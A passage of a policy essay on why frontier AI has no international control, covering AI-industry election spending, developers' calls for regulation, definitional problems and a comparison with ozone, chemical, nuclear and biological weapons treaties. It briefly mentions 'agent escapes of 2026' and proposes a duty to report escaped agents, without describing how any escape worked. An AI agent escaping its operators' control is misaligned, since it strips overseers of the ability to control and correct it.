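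Bores had more AI money behind him than against him, which weakens the case that the industry bought this result. UA.News, citing CNBC's analysis of official filings, reports that an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million for him, while Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million against him. Across all federal races up to 20 October, groups that wanted stronger safeguards spent about $39 million and Leading the Future spent about $34 million.

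The spending may still have frightened other politicians, an effect that vote counts would not show. But the networks became more cautious as the public turned against data centres. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reported that only 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Both camps had mixed results in November. Darline Graham, a Senate candidate in South Carolina, lost despite $4.8 million from two committees (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reported that Brockman had withdrawn from a further $25 million donation in September.

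Some developers have also asked for rules, which is evidence that not all of the industry opposes control. OpenAI proposed licences in 2023 and mandatory national regulation in 2026, and Anthropic asked for a legal process to block unsafe releases. But a company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version that suits it. OpenAI's president was funding opponents of state safety laws while the company asked for federal ones.

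Commercial interest is a large part of why American rules are weak. It explains much less about China, where the government can overrule its companies, or about the lack of a treaty. Governments have not tried to negotiate a treaty, so few companies have had to lobby against one.

### Defining the object and keeping pace

Governments have written rules for AI despite the difficulties that Scherer and others expected in defining it and locating the work. The European Union, South Korea and several American states adopted compute thresholds, and China defined the services it covers by their audience. These difficulties are therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to world-wide control.

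The difficulty of definition makes those rules go out of date as data and algorithms improve, but other treaties have dealt with similar problems. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, including newly invented ones. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, a large majority of members can tighten the limits on listed chemicals for all members. An AI treaty could use the same methods, so the difficulty of definition is a reason to expect a treaty with loopholes and frequent revisions rather than no treaty.

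### Technologies that did come under international control

A comparison with earlier treaties helps to show which obstacles matter most.

| | Producers | Detection | Substitutes | Prior disaster | International control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Few large companies | Fairly easy: large plants, and gases that scientists can measure in the air | Close at hand by 1987 | Ozone hole, reported in 1985 | Phase-out, with limits on trade with non-members |
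| Chemical weapons | Few states with stockpiles, but thousands of plants able to make ingredients | Moderate | Other weapons | Gas attacks in the First World War and the Iran–Iraq war | Ban with inspections |
| Nuclear material | Few states | Fairly easy for large plants | Allies' protection and help with civilian nuclear power | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Inspections, mostly of states without nuclear weapons |
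| Biological weapons | Potentially many laboratories | Very hard | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Japanese attacks in China, little known at the time | Ban without inspections |
| Frontier AI | Few companies, mostly in two countries | Fairly easy for large training runs, very hard for copies and small experiments | None for the most capable models | None on that scale | None |

Very few companies train frontier AI models, so the number of producers does not seem to explain the absence of world-wide control. Detecting violations matters mainly for whether a treaty works, not for whether governments can agree to one. For example, governments banned biological weapons without any means of checking compliance, and the Soviet Union violated the ban on a huge scale.

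Whether substitutes exist seems to matter more. DuPont, the largest producer of ozone-damaging chemicals, opposed limits on them for years but supported international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell replacements. The United States gave up biological weapons while it had nuclear ones, and the nuclear powers accepted a treaty that let them keep their own bombs. In each case the leading powers gave up something they could spare, but the US and Chinese governments do not see frontier AI that way.

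A disaster makes international control more likely but does not guarantee it. The bombing of Hiroshima led to serious proposals within a year, but the Baruch Plan failed, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the bombing. The agent escapes of 2026 were much milder, and governments responded mainly with voluntary declarations. Four earlier technologies are too few to establish a general rule, especially since all four eventually came under a treaty.

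### The case against world-wide control

Some people would welcome the absence of world-wide control. Kurzweil expected that enforcing a general halt would require a totalitarian system, and Howard feared that licensing would concentrate power in the licensed companies. A world authority would raise both worries, since people who disliked its decisions could not move to a country it did not govern.

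The first plans for a new technology may also contain serious mistakes. The Acheson–Lilienthal report relied partly on "denatured" nuclear fuel, which experts at the time believed could not be turned into a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that such fuel is not technically possible. If governments had adopted the plan, they would have based a world-wide system partly on this error. Separate rules let governments compare results. For example, other governments can see whether California's reports or Illinois's audits prove useful before copying them.

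This argument is strong against a permanent authority with power over all advanced AI. It is weaker when one country's mistake can harm the rest, because most governments then have no say over a risk their citizens bear, and learning by trial and error may do too much harm. The argument also has little force against modest measures, such as a duty to report escaped agents to other governments, which would not give anyone control over research.
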